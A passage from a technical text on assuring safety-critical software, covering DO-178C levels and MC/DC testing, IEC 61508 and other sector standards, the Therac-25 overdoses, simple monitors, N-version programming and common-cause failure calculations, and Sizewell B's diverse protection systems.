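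DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, was published in 2011 and modestly revised DO-178B of 1992. According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, the committee thought DO-178B already balanced effort and confidence well, so it aimed to update the standard "without raising the bar". European regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show that software meets the certification rules. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

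| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The counts come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, which also gives the limit for the aircraft failure condition matching each level, such as 10⁻⁹ for Level A.

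The largest step is from D to C. At Level D, developers mainly show that the software's high-level requirements match what the aircraft needs, and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds checks on the detailed design and the source code. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B. One is the strictest form of test coverage, and the other is a check on any machine code the compiler produced without a matching line of source code.

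In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study supported by the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the unwritten argument behind DO-178C. They found that the differences between Levels A and B all concern confidence. Developers of Level A software need stronger reasons to believe that it works, but the software doesn't have to do anything more. They also found that the standard requires results but leaves the method open, so an applicant can propose its own activities if the certification authority agrees.

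### Independence and traceability

From Level B upwards, someone other than the author must do many of the technical checks, including checking that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the code. A second reader may still make the same mistake if the requirement is ambiguous, so other objectives call for clear and consistent requirements.

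Traceability means recording which requirement each part of the design, piece of code and test serves. A reviewer can follow these records forwards from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and backwards from the code to find any that serves no requirement.

The program that guards the rotating blade has code of the second kind. It must stop the blade whenever the cover rises 5 mm, but it reads the start button first, and no requirement mentions that button. A reviewer who asks why the code reads the button has found the fault. If the programmer had added this check on purpose, perhaps so that mechanics could watch the blade turn, the behaviour would be a derived requirement under DO-178C. The developers would have to report it to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system.

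Tracing can miss such a fault if the records are coarse. A team that traces the whole stopping routine to the requirement to stop the blade may never look at the individual conditions inside it.

### Three conditions and four tests

Measuring test coverage can also reveal the fault. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests based on requirements cannot by themselves show that a program does nothing beyond those requirements.

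Suppose the maker has fitted the second cover switch, and the program decides whether to stop the blade like this:

stop = (A or B) and C

A is true when the first switch reads open, B when the second reads open, and C when nobody is holding the start button. The fault is that the expression includes C. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision.

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, which a single test achieves here. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false. Two tests can achieve that, one with the cover open and the button released, and the other with the cover shut and the button held. The blade correctly stops in the first test and runs in the second. These tests also give every condition both of its values, as Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* shows for the same expression, but they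 do not reveal the fault.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | First switch (A) | Second switch (B) | Start button (C) | Program's action | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Shut | Released | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | Shut | Open | Released | Stop | Stop |
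| 3 | Shut | Shut | Released | Run | Run |
| 4 | Open | Shut | Held | Run | Stop |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the first switch, and the outcome changes, so the first switch matters by itself. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the second switch, and tests 1 and 4 for the button. The tester finds the fault in test 4, where the blade keeps spinning under an open cover.

This works only if the tester takes the required action from the requirements. A tester who worked from the code would see that the program keeps the blade running and record that as the correct result, so DO-178C does not count tests written from the code. The tests also can't reveal the fault if the requirements contain the exception for the start button, because test 4 would then pass.

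A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, that is 37 tests compared with 69 billion, which would take 22 years at 100 tests a second. Such long decisions are rare. According to figures from Hayhurst and colleagues, 81 percent of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five Level A avionics units had a single condition, where MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage, and only 1.5 percent had six or more. Still, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

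Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests running every source statement may run 75 percent or less of the machine code. This gap is why Level A has its extra check on the compiler's output.

### IEC 61508 and its tables of techniques

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, grades techniques instead of objectives. Its tables list methods for each stage of development and state how strongly the standard recommends each one at each SIL. These rows are from the 2010 edition:

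| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Branch coverage | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal methods for requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

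Branch coverage is close to decision coverage. Formal methods are mathematical ways of writing and checking specifications. A "highly recommended" technique is nearly compulsory, since a developer who omits it should explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

Tables like these show an inexperienced team what to do, which DO-178C's objectives often don't. But a team can apply every technique badly and still tick every row. The standard partly addresses this in an annex on the properties that the techniques should give the software, such as completeness and freedom from design faults, so that an assessor can ask what each technique achieved.

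### Why a SIL is not a measured failure rate

A developer who completes all the work required for SIL 3 may claim that the software is good enough for a SIL 3 function, which on the low-demand scale fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This claim is based on the work done rather than on a count of failures. Two teams could therefore do the same work and get the same certificate, even if one leaves a fault that shows up every month and the other leaves none.

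The tenfold steps between levels are also a convention. Going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 makes branch coverage and several other techniques highly recommended, but there is no reason to expect these changes to divide the failure rate by exactly ten. If the plant moved its shutdown program to a reactor with different pressures and faster reactions, the measured failure rate could change a great deal, but the certificate would stay the same.

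The plant's engineers should therefore treat the SIL as a limit on what they may claim. Their figure of 10⁻⁴ for the shutdown software is an assumption, which is reasonable if the software is developed to SIL 3. They can also check a figure of this size by running 30,000 realistic simulated demands, which is feasible because the program only reads a pressure sensor and closes a valve.

### Cars, trains, medical devices and nuclear plants

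ISO 26262-6, the software part of the road-vehicle standard, has graded tables much like those of IEC 61508-3 and highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but none for software.

In 2023, EN 50716 replaced Europe's separate standards for railway signalling software and on-board train software. It has a grade below SIL 1 called basic integrity, and it specifies which roles one person may hold at the same time. For instance, a tester may not test code they wrote.

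IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, does not use software failure rates. It requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail and then consider what injury could follow. If an infusion pump could kill a patient with an overdose, its software is in Class C, the strictest, however good the code is. A separate mechanical limit on the flow could move the software to a lower class, because only safeguards outside the software count. This approach is crude, but it prevents a manufacturer from using an optimistic probability to justify a lower class.

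In nuclear plants, IEC 61513 covers the whole instrumentation and control system. IEC 60880 covers software for the most important functions, Category A, and IEC 62138 covers software for Categories B and C. IEC's nuclear standards suggest claiming no better than about 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for a single software-based system. A plant that needs better than that has to add a different system.

| Sector and standard | Grades | What sets the grade | Numerical target for software | Who checks |
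|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: DO-178C | A (strictest) to E | Worst effect on the aircraft | None | Aviation authority or its delegates |
| General industry: IEC 61508-3 | SIL 1 to 4 (strictest) | Risk reduction the function must provide | None for software alone, only for the whole function | Assessor, more independent at higher SILs |
| Cars: ISO 26262-6 | ASIL A to D (strictest) | Severity, exposure and controllability | None | Independent assessor, sometimes from the same company |
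| Rail: EN 50716 | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 (strictest) | Tolerable rate of the hazard | None for software alone, only for the whole function | Independent assessor, with a rail authority approving the system |
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | A to C (strictest) | Worst injury after outside safeguards | None, because failure is assumed | Device regulator or an approved private body |
| Nuclear: IEC 61513 and 60880 | Category A (strictest) to C | The function's importance to plant safety | A limit on claims, about 10⁻⁴ per demand for a system | Nuclear regulator |

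Level A is the strictest grade in aviation, but Class A is the least strict in medicine, so a supplier who offers "Level A software" should name the standard.

### Choosing when several standards apply

The law or the regulator often decides which standard applies. An airliner's maker could in theory propose an alternative to DO-178C, but would have to persuade the authority that the alternative is as good. Where the developer has a choice, the most specific standard that covers the product is usually the best starting point, because it was written with the sector's hazards in mind. According to IEC (2026), IEC 61508 is meant both as a basis for sector standards and for direct use where none exists.

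One product may still need two standards. The blade machine falls under IEC 62061, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to machinery, but IEC (2026) excludes the design of complex programmable subsystems from the scope of IEC 62061. The maker can buy a safety controller developed to IEC 61508 and use IEC 62061 to integrate it into the machine. If the maker designs its own controller, it needs IEC 61508-3 for the controller's software.

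The choice is harder when a component comes from another sector. Makers of self-driving loaders and other mobile machines want laser scanners, but few suppliers have developed such sensors to IEC 61508, so they look to parts that carmakers use under ISO 26262. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, says the next edition of IEC 61508 begins to address this kind of reuse. Nobody should use a simple table to convert an ASIL to a SIL, such as ASIL D to SIL 4, because an ASIL includes an estimate of how well drivers can avoid the harm, and a loader in a quarry may have no driver. The buyer should compare the two standards' requirements one by one, do any missing work, and check that the supplier's assumptions hold for the new machine.

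Within one standard, developers must also decide how to grade a computer that does several jobs. All its software gets the strictest grade any of the jobs needs, unless they can show that the less important parts cannot interfere with the rest. Grading everything at the top level is simple, but Holloway and Graydon point out that this puts effort into software whose failure would do little harm. That effort might have prevented worse failures elsewhere.

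### The third edition of IEC 61508

As of early December 2026, the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. IEC circulated a draft of the new software part in February 2025 for a vote that ended that May, and registered the final text for approval on 1 June 2026. Voting closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still lists the new edition as in development, with no published result. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, a contract that requires "IEC 61508" should name the edition.

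The most useful change for anyone setting requirements is a clearer separation between SIL and systematic capability, two terms already in the 2010 edition. The SIL is the safety integrity level that a safety function needs. Systematic capability is the rating a component has achieved, from SC 1 to SC 4, for how well its developers guarded against mistakes in specification, design and code.

Suppose the reactor shutdown needs SIL 3. A controller whose software has a systematic capability of SC 3 is suitable as far as design mistakes are concerned, provided the plant follows the supplier's safety manual. The shutdown as a whole will still not reach SIL 3 if the feed valve sticks too often, or if the pressure sensor has software with a capability of only SC 2. Suppliers who advertise a "SIL 3 controller" may lead buyers to think that installing one makes the function SIL 3.

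Several other changes affect the developers' daily work:

- Reused software gets requirements in the main text, including what it must satisfy to reach SC 3 and SC 4. These build on a separate 2016 document.
- Compilers and other tools that developers use away from the running system get a new annex of requirements.
- Developers must analyse how the software could fail while they are designing its architecture, when changes are still cheap. In the 2010 edition this analysis belongs to the later safety assessment.
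- After a modification, new rules apply to regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that the change has broken nothing else.

The new general part also has more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who check the work. None of these changes provides a measured failure rate for software.

### Does more rigour make software safer?

Even with good data, it would be hard to test these standards by comparing how often Level A, B and C software fails in service, because the most critical programs also tend to get the best engineers, the simplest designs and the most backup systems. The data are also poor. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) complained that the software industry had almost no records of the causes or effects of failures. Carmakers, by contrast, could draw on national databases of fatal crashes.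 He also wrote that MC/DC was extremely costly and that studies had not yet substantiated its benefits.

The reasoning behind the grades is also hard to recover. At Level D, developers following DO-178C must show that high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements and are accurate, consistent and traceable. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why this is enough for Level D but not for Level C. Committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on why, and even less on which levels each objective should apply to. Pothon reports that the committee had planned to write a rationale for every objective early on, which would have helped settle its debates, but finished the text too late for that.

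The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes the broadest case against relying on process. A factory can judge its products by sampling because it makes the same item thousands of times. Software teams rarely build the same thing twice, so a good process is much weaker evidence that the next program will be sound. Even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. The council wanted developers to state exactly which properties their system would have and under what assumptions, then give direct evidence for those properties.

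For the blade machine, the claim might be that the blade always stops within a second of the cover rising 5 mm, provided at least one switch works. Direct evidence could include an analysis showing that no path through the program leaves the motor running while either switch reads open. That analysis would expose the start-button fault whatever process the programmer had followed. Jackson, whose article builds on the council's report, adds the example of a radiotherapy machine in Panama. US regulators had certified it, but its poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001.

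The council admitted that its approach requires skills that were in short supply, and that the evidence might be unaffordable for some systems. A regulator must also judge a new argument for every product, which takes more expertise than checking a list of objectives. Process still matters even with direct evidence, because the developer has to show that the program in the machine is the one that was analysed.

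Aviation's defenders reply by pointing to its record, which few industries could match. Daniels and Tudor report no airliner losses from software that failed to meet its requirements. That record covers nearly 30 years of passenger service under DO-178B and DO-178C up to 2022, when some 27,000 commercial jets were flying. If aircraft with this software had flown a billion hours in that time without such a loss, the rate of these losses for all the software on board would be below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, at 95 percent confidence.

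This is good evidence that the whole system works, including backup computers, pilots and regulators who study every accident. It does not show which of the 71 objectives matter, or whether MC/DC is worth its cost. The record is also an average over many programs, and a new one could be much worse. The council's complaint was mainly about what anyone can know about a particular system before it enters service, and the record does not resolve that.

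The two sides agree that the greatest danger lies in the requirements. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link, and the council wrote that failures from mistaken assumptions about a system's surroundings are far more common than failures from simple coding errors. DO-178C assumes that the requirements given to software developers are already safe, because aircraft makers check them in a separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon warn that adopting DO-178C alone would poorly serve industries in which software developers write their own requirements. A drone start-up that adopted all 71 objectives but had no such safety process could still carefully implement unsafe requirements.

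## Designing the system so that a software failure does not cause harm

Software developed to the strictest grade may still contain faults, or may correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Designers therefore arrange the rest of the system so that a wrong command does no harm. They can remove the hazard, limit what the software can command, provide a safe state, add an interlock or a monitor, or install several channels. It makes sense to consider them in that order because removing the hazard works however bad the software is, while extra channels help only if they rarely fail together, which is hard to establish.

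### Removing the hazard or limiting the command

The blade machine needs an interlock because people open the cover to clean it. If a water jet could clean the blade with the cover bolted shut, nobody would have to reach inside in normal use, and the start-button fault would endanger only mechanics. The chemical plant could install a vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure the reaction can produce, so a failed shutdown would not burst it. Such changes cost far less during design than after construction, so designers need to consider them before anyone writes code.

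If a hazard cannot be removed, the designer can limit how much the software can affect it. A mechanical stop can keep a valve from exceeding a safe flow, whatever the program commands. A limit inside the software is weaker because a fault or a bad requirement can defeat it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS had a limit on each stabilizer movement but none on the total from repeated movements. Limits can also reduce performance, which is why Boeing had loosened the limit on each movement.

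### A safe state, and why an aircraft in flight has none

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without danger, such as a stopped blade, halted trains or a radiotherapy beam that is off. A fail-safe design puts the system in that state when something breaks. On the blade machine, an electric current could hold the brake off against a spring. A cut wire, a power failure or a dead computer would then interrupt the current, and the spring would apply the brake and stop the blade.

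Designers often add a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that cuts the power unless the program sends it regular pulses. The timer detects a frozen program, but not one that runs on time and gives wrong answers. A program with the start-button fault would keep sending pulses and holding the brake off.

Some safe states need active help. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to continue.

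An aircraft in flight has no simple safe state. If its flight control computers switched off at cruising altitude, the crew would still have to control the aircraft until it landed, perhaps hours later. Holding the last command would not work, because the right command changes with every gust and turn. The control function must therefore survive failures, usually by passing to another computer, then to a simpler control program or a mechanical link. Individual functions can still have a safe state. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, stays inactive when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, and the pilots fly without it.

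### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. The best interlocks do not depend on the software they guard against. If the cover switch on the blade machine directly broke the motor's power circuit, the motor could not drive the blade while the cover was open, whatever the program did.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is an unusually clear example of why such interlocks matter. It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the target and filter into place for X-ray treatment, and moved magnets that spread the beam into place for electron treatment. If the turntable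 was in the wrong position, a patient could receive a huge dose.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains how the Therac-25 lost some of the hardware protection of earlier models. The computer was an addition to the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, which could work without it and kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. One programmer wrote the software, starting from Therac-6 code.

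In March 1983, AECL drew up a fault tree for its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the analysis. The tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to its selecting the wrong mode. AECL did not justify either number in its report, and both apparently covered only hardware failures in the computer. The analysis therefore left out the software, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on it.

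Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
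| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Chronic ulcer that needed skin grafts |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of related complications |

### Two faults in the same machine

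At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and quickly started the beam. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made in that time. The program had already set the beam for X-rays, but a separate part of it moved the turntable to the electron position. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked whether the beam setting matched the turntable position.

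The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The screen showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 requested, because the intense beam had saturated the radiation detectors. The operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the malfunction by typing fast.

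The 1987 accident had a different cause. While waiting for treatment to start, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter held only one byte, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light. The beam came on with no target in place and nothing to spread it. AECL corrected the code by setting the variable to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

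The data-entry fault that killed two people at Tyler, Texas, was also in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students were learning to use it. The students triggered the fault by making unusual corrections at the keyboard, but it was only a nuisance because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

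In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators had AECL tell its customers to stop routine treatments, and the restriction lasted until August. AECL then added a hardware circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent sensor for the turntable's position and other interlocks. These protect against faults that nobody has found yet, whereas correcting the code fault found at Tyler would not have fixed the counter fault at Yakima. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL also changed its fault trees, giving every software event a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. That figure is crude but plausible, since six overdoses would match it exactly if the eleven machines had run for a total of 60,000 hours.

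AECL's early confidence had some basis, since the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the software alone, because AECL had no proper system for following up accident reports and let operators leave the safe state by pressing one key. After the Hamilton overdose, Canada's regulator asked for a full reset after any dose-rate malfunction, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. A compulsory reset would probably have prevented the first Tyler patient's second dose.

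### A simple monitor over a complex controller

An interlock suits a condition such as an open cover. Other dangers depend on how several measurements change, so designers add a monitor. This is a small program or circuit that checks a complex controller and intervenes when the system approaches danger. The chemical plant's controller might use thousands of lines of code to get the most product from each batch. Its monitor could simply close the feed valve if the temperature passed 180 °C or rose by more than 5 °C in a minute.

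The monitor can be much simpler than the control software because it does not have to run the reactor well. Its small size makes it more practical to test and to prove correct mathematically. Engineers now also use simple monitors to supervise neural networks, whose workings are hard to check.

If the controller gives a dangerous command 10⁻³ times an hour and the monitor misses one in 100, dangerous commands will get through 10⁻⁵ times an hour. The monitor needs its own sensors, as the plant's shutdown does. Those sensors must also keep working in an emergency, which the Therac-25's detectors failed to do because they saturated.

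The threshold is also difficult to set, because a low one stops good batches and a high one may leave too little time to act. There must also be a safe state that the monitor can put the system in. At the plant it can close a valve, but on an aircraft it has to hand control to something else that can fly it.

### Why identical copies do not help

Three computers can vote on an output, so that two working computers outvote a failed one. This works well against random hardware failures, but if all three run the same program on the same input, a software fault gives them all the same wrong output, and the vote accepts it. Computers that read separate sensors may occasionally avoid a fault that only a very precise input triggers, but designers should not rely on this.

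Software diversity is meant to keep a fault in one program from causing the whole system to fail. In N-version programming, which researchers proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams write several programs from one specification and a voter compares their outputs. With recovery blocks, a related method, the system runs one version, tests its answer and tries another version if the test fails.

If software versions fail independently, voting among them makes a system failure very unlikely. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three versions once a second and votes on their outputs, where each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ over an hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

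### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

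The researchers then ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently at the average rate, more than one would have failed on only about 170 inputs, and eight would practically never have failed at once. At the 99 percent confidence level, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

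Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed its main conclusion.

They also point out that all such experiments can detect shared failures only if these are fairly common. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and shared failures occur 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no shared failures, and engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

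Diversity can still improve reliability, despite the experiment's findings. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that voting among three of the students' versions brought considerable benefits on average. They also cite aircraft flight controls and railway signalling as diverse systems that have proved very reliable in service. Zhao's *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016) reports that Airbus's A320 family had flown some 80 million times by 2013, apparently without a critical failure of its flight control systems. This record is good evidence for those systems, but regulators had to decide whether to certify them long before it was available.

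Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and revived interest in the method. *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Jones, 2026) mentions a new paper in which coding agents work from Knight and Leveson's specification, though its author reportedly does not claim to have achieved high dependability. Cheap versions can still fail together, and those from one model may well share coding patterns and misinterpretations of the specification, so a designer would need to measure how often they fail together.

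### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In 1985, the researchers Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that versions can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder to handle. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that one version fails is E[θ]. Two separately written versions both fail with this probability:

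E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result if the versions failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. It cannot be negative, so versions written this way do no better on average than versions that fail independently, and they do as well only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two versions of a program never fail on 99 percent of inputs, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing on any input in the other 1 percent. The probability that one version fails on a random input is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if the versions failed independently. If the first version has just failed, the input must be in that 1 percent, so the second version's chance of failing rises from one in a thousand to one in ten.

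Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that the teams need not work in the same way. If a designer forces them to use different methods, inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. The probability that both versions fail becomes:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for it. In the example, if only a tenth of the hard inputs are hard for both methods, the two versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁵. If none are, they never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

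This supports deliberately making the programs different rather than only keeping the teams separate. At the chemical plant, one channel could shut the reactor down on high pressure and the other on high temperature, using different sensors and calculations. But a designer cannot use the model to find the covariance for a particular pair of programs. A mistake in a specification that both teams use would also defeat both methods.

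### What a 5 percent common-cause share does

Engineers often summarise dependence as the share of each channel's failures that also affect the others. Suppose either of two channels can shut down a reactor, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If they are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If 5 percent of failures have a common cause, the calculation changes:

1. Common causes defeat both channels with probability 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵.
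2. Separate failures coincide with probability (0.95 × 10⁻³)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷.
3. The total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 51 times the figure for independence.

The table also includes a third channel, on the assumption that any one channel can shut down the reactor and that a common-cause failure disables all three.

| Common-cause share | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
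| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% (identical faults) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

If common causes account for 5 percent of failures, the third channel improves the result by less than 2 percent. The money would do more good if spent on reducing the common causes, for example by buying a different kind of sensor. The third channel could also make the plant harder to run, because each channel that can stop the reactor by itself adds false shutdowns.

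The share is usually estimated by judgement, and small changes in it matter. In the example with the hard inputs, it is about 10 percent, although the two teams had no contact. Burns and Littlewood conclude that knowing two versions each fail at 10⁻³ does not justify claiming 10⁻⁶ for the pair, and that working out how dependent the versions are is about as difficult as assessing the whole system directly.

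### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that a system's two channels fail independently. Channel A does the full job and is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults. Channel B does only what safety requires and is simple enough that it may have none. Zhao's example is a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs yes or no. It may need only a few lines of code, so its developers have a realistic chance of getting every line right.

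The claim about channel A is the usual one, a probability p_A that it fails on a random demand. The claim about channel B is the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail in its intended use. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. Channel B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
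3. The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

This multiplication is valid because the demand does not affect whether B is perfect. A difficult demand can make two imperfect programs fail together, but it cannot introduce a fault into a fault-free program.

The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. For instance, both channels could be wrong because the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes that defeat both channels, which gives:

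C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which p_A and p_B are both 10⁻³ and C is 10⁻⁵, which it says is the lowest common-cause figure the British nuclear industry allows anyone to claim. The result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from C. The example is only illustrative, partly because it applies a limit stated per operating hour to demands.

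A p_B of 10⁻³ is also a strong claim, because it means that only one in 1,000 programs of this kind, developed in this way, would contain a relevant fault. But even if an assessor puts the chance of a fault in B at one in ten, the same formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about a ninth of the figure for channel A alone.

Burns and Littlewood apply the idea to control programs that must meet deadlines. Their channel A uses the processor's advanced features, and engineers measure its running times. Channel B runs only the critical calculations on a fixed timetable, so engineers can calculate its longest possible running time instead of relying on measurements that might miss it. However, B uses the hardware inefficiently and leaves out much of what A does.

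### Sizewell B's two protection systems

The designers of Sizewell B, an English nuclear station that began generating power in 1995, paired a complex protection system with a simpler one. The primary system, the more complex of the two, uses software to monitor the reactor and shut it down when necessary. Four sets of computers do this in parallel, but they run the same software, so they protect mainly against hardware failures.

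The original target for this system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. Britain's nuclear inspectors wanted evidence that the developers had worked to a high standard and that independent specialists had checked the finished program. A claim of 10⁻⁴ was hard to support for software of that size, and the figure in the accepted safety case was 10⁻³.

The station could accept the weaker figure because it also has a secondary protection system, which uses hard-wired magnetic logic and no software. This system covers the more frequent emergencies, those expected more often than about once in 1,000 years. Suppose one such emergency occurs every ten years. With the primary system alone, a shutdown would fail 10⁻⁴ times a year, as in the earlier plant example. If the secondary system fails in one of every 1,000 cases where the primary fails, the rate falls to 10⁻⁷ a year. The secondary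 system does not have to cover every emergency, because one expected once in 10,000 years reaches the same 10⁻⁷ with the primary system alone.

Pairing a software-based reactor shutdown system with one that contains no software is much more convincing than using two versions of the same software, because a software fault cannot spread to the second system. Both systems can still fail together if the engineers misjudged which conditions require a shutdown, or if the control rods that both systems release do not drop.

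Zhao cites a much lower claimed failure probability, 10⁻⁹ per demand, for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK EPR, a more recent reactor design. That claim can hold only if causes that disable all of those systems at once arise on no more than one demand in a billion.

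## Showing that the target is met: testing, proof and operating history

However well engineers design the surrounding system, someone must still show that the software itself is reliable enough. In the chemical plant, the shutdown program may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The plant's engineers can test the program, study its record in other plants, or prove mathematically that it matches its specification. Testing alone can support this target, but for complex software, no known combination of methods can confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before the system enters service.

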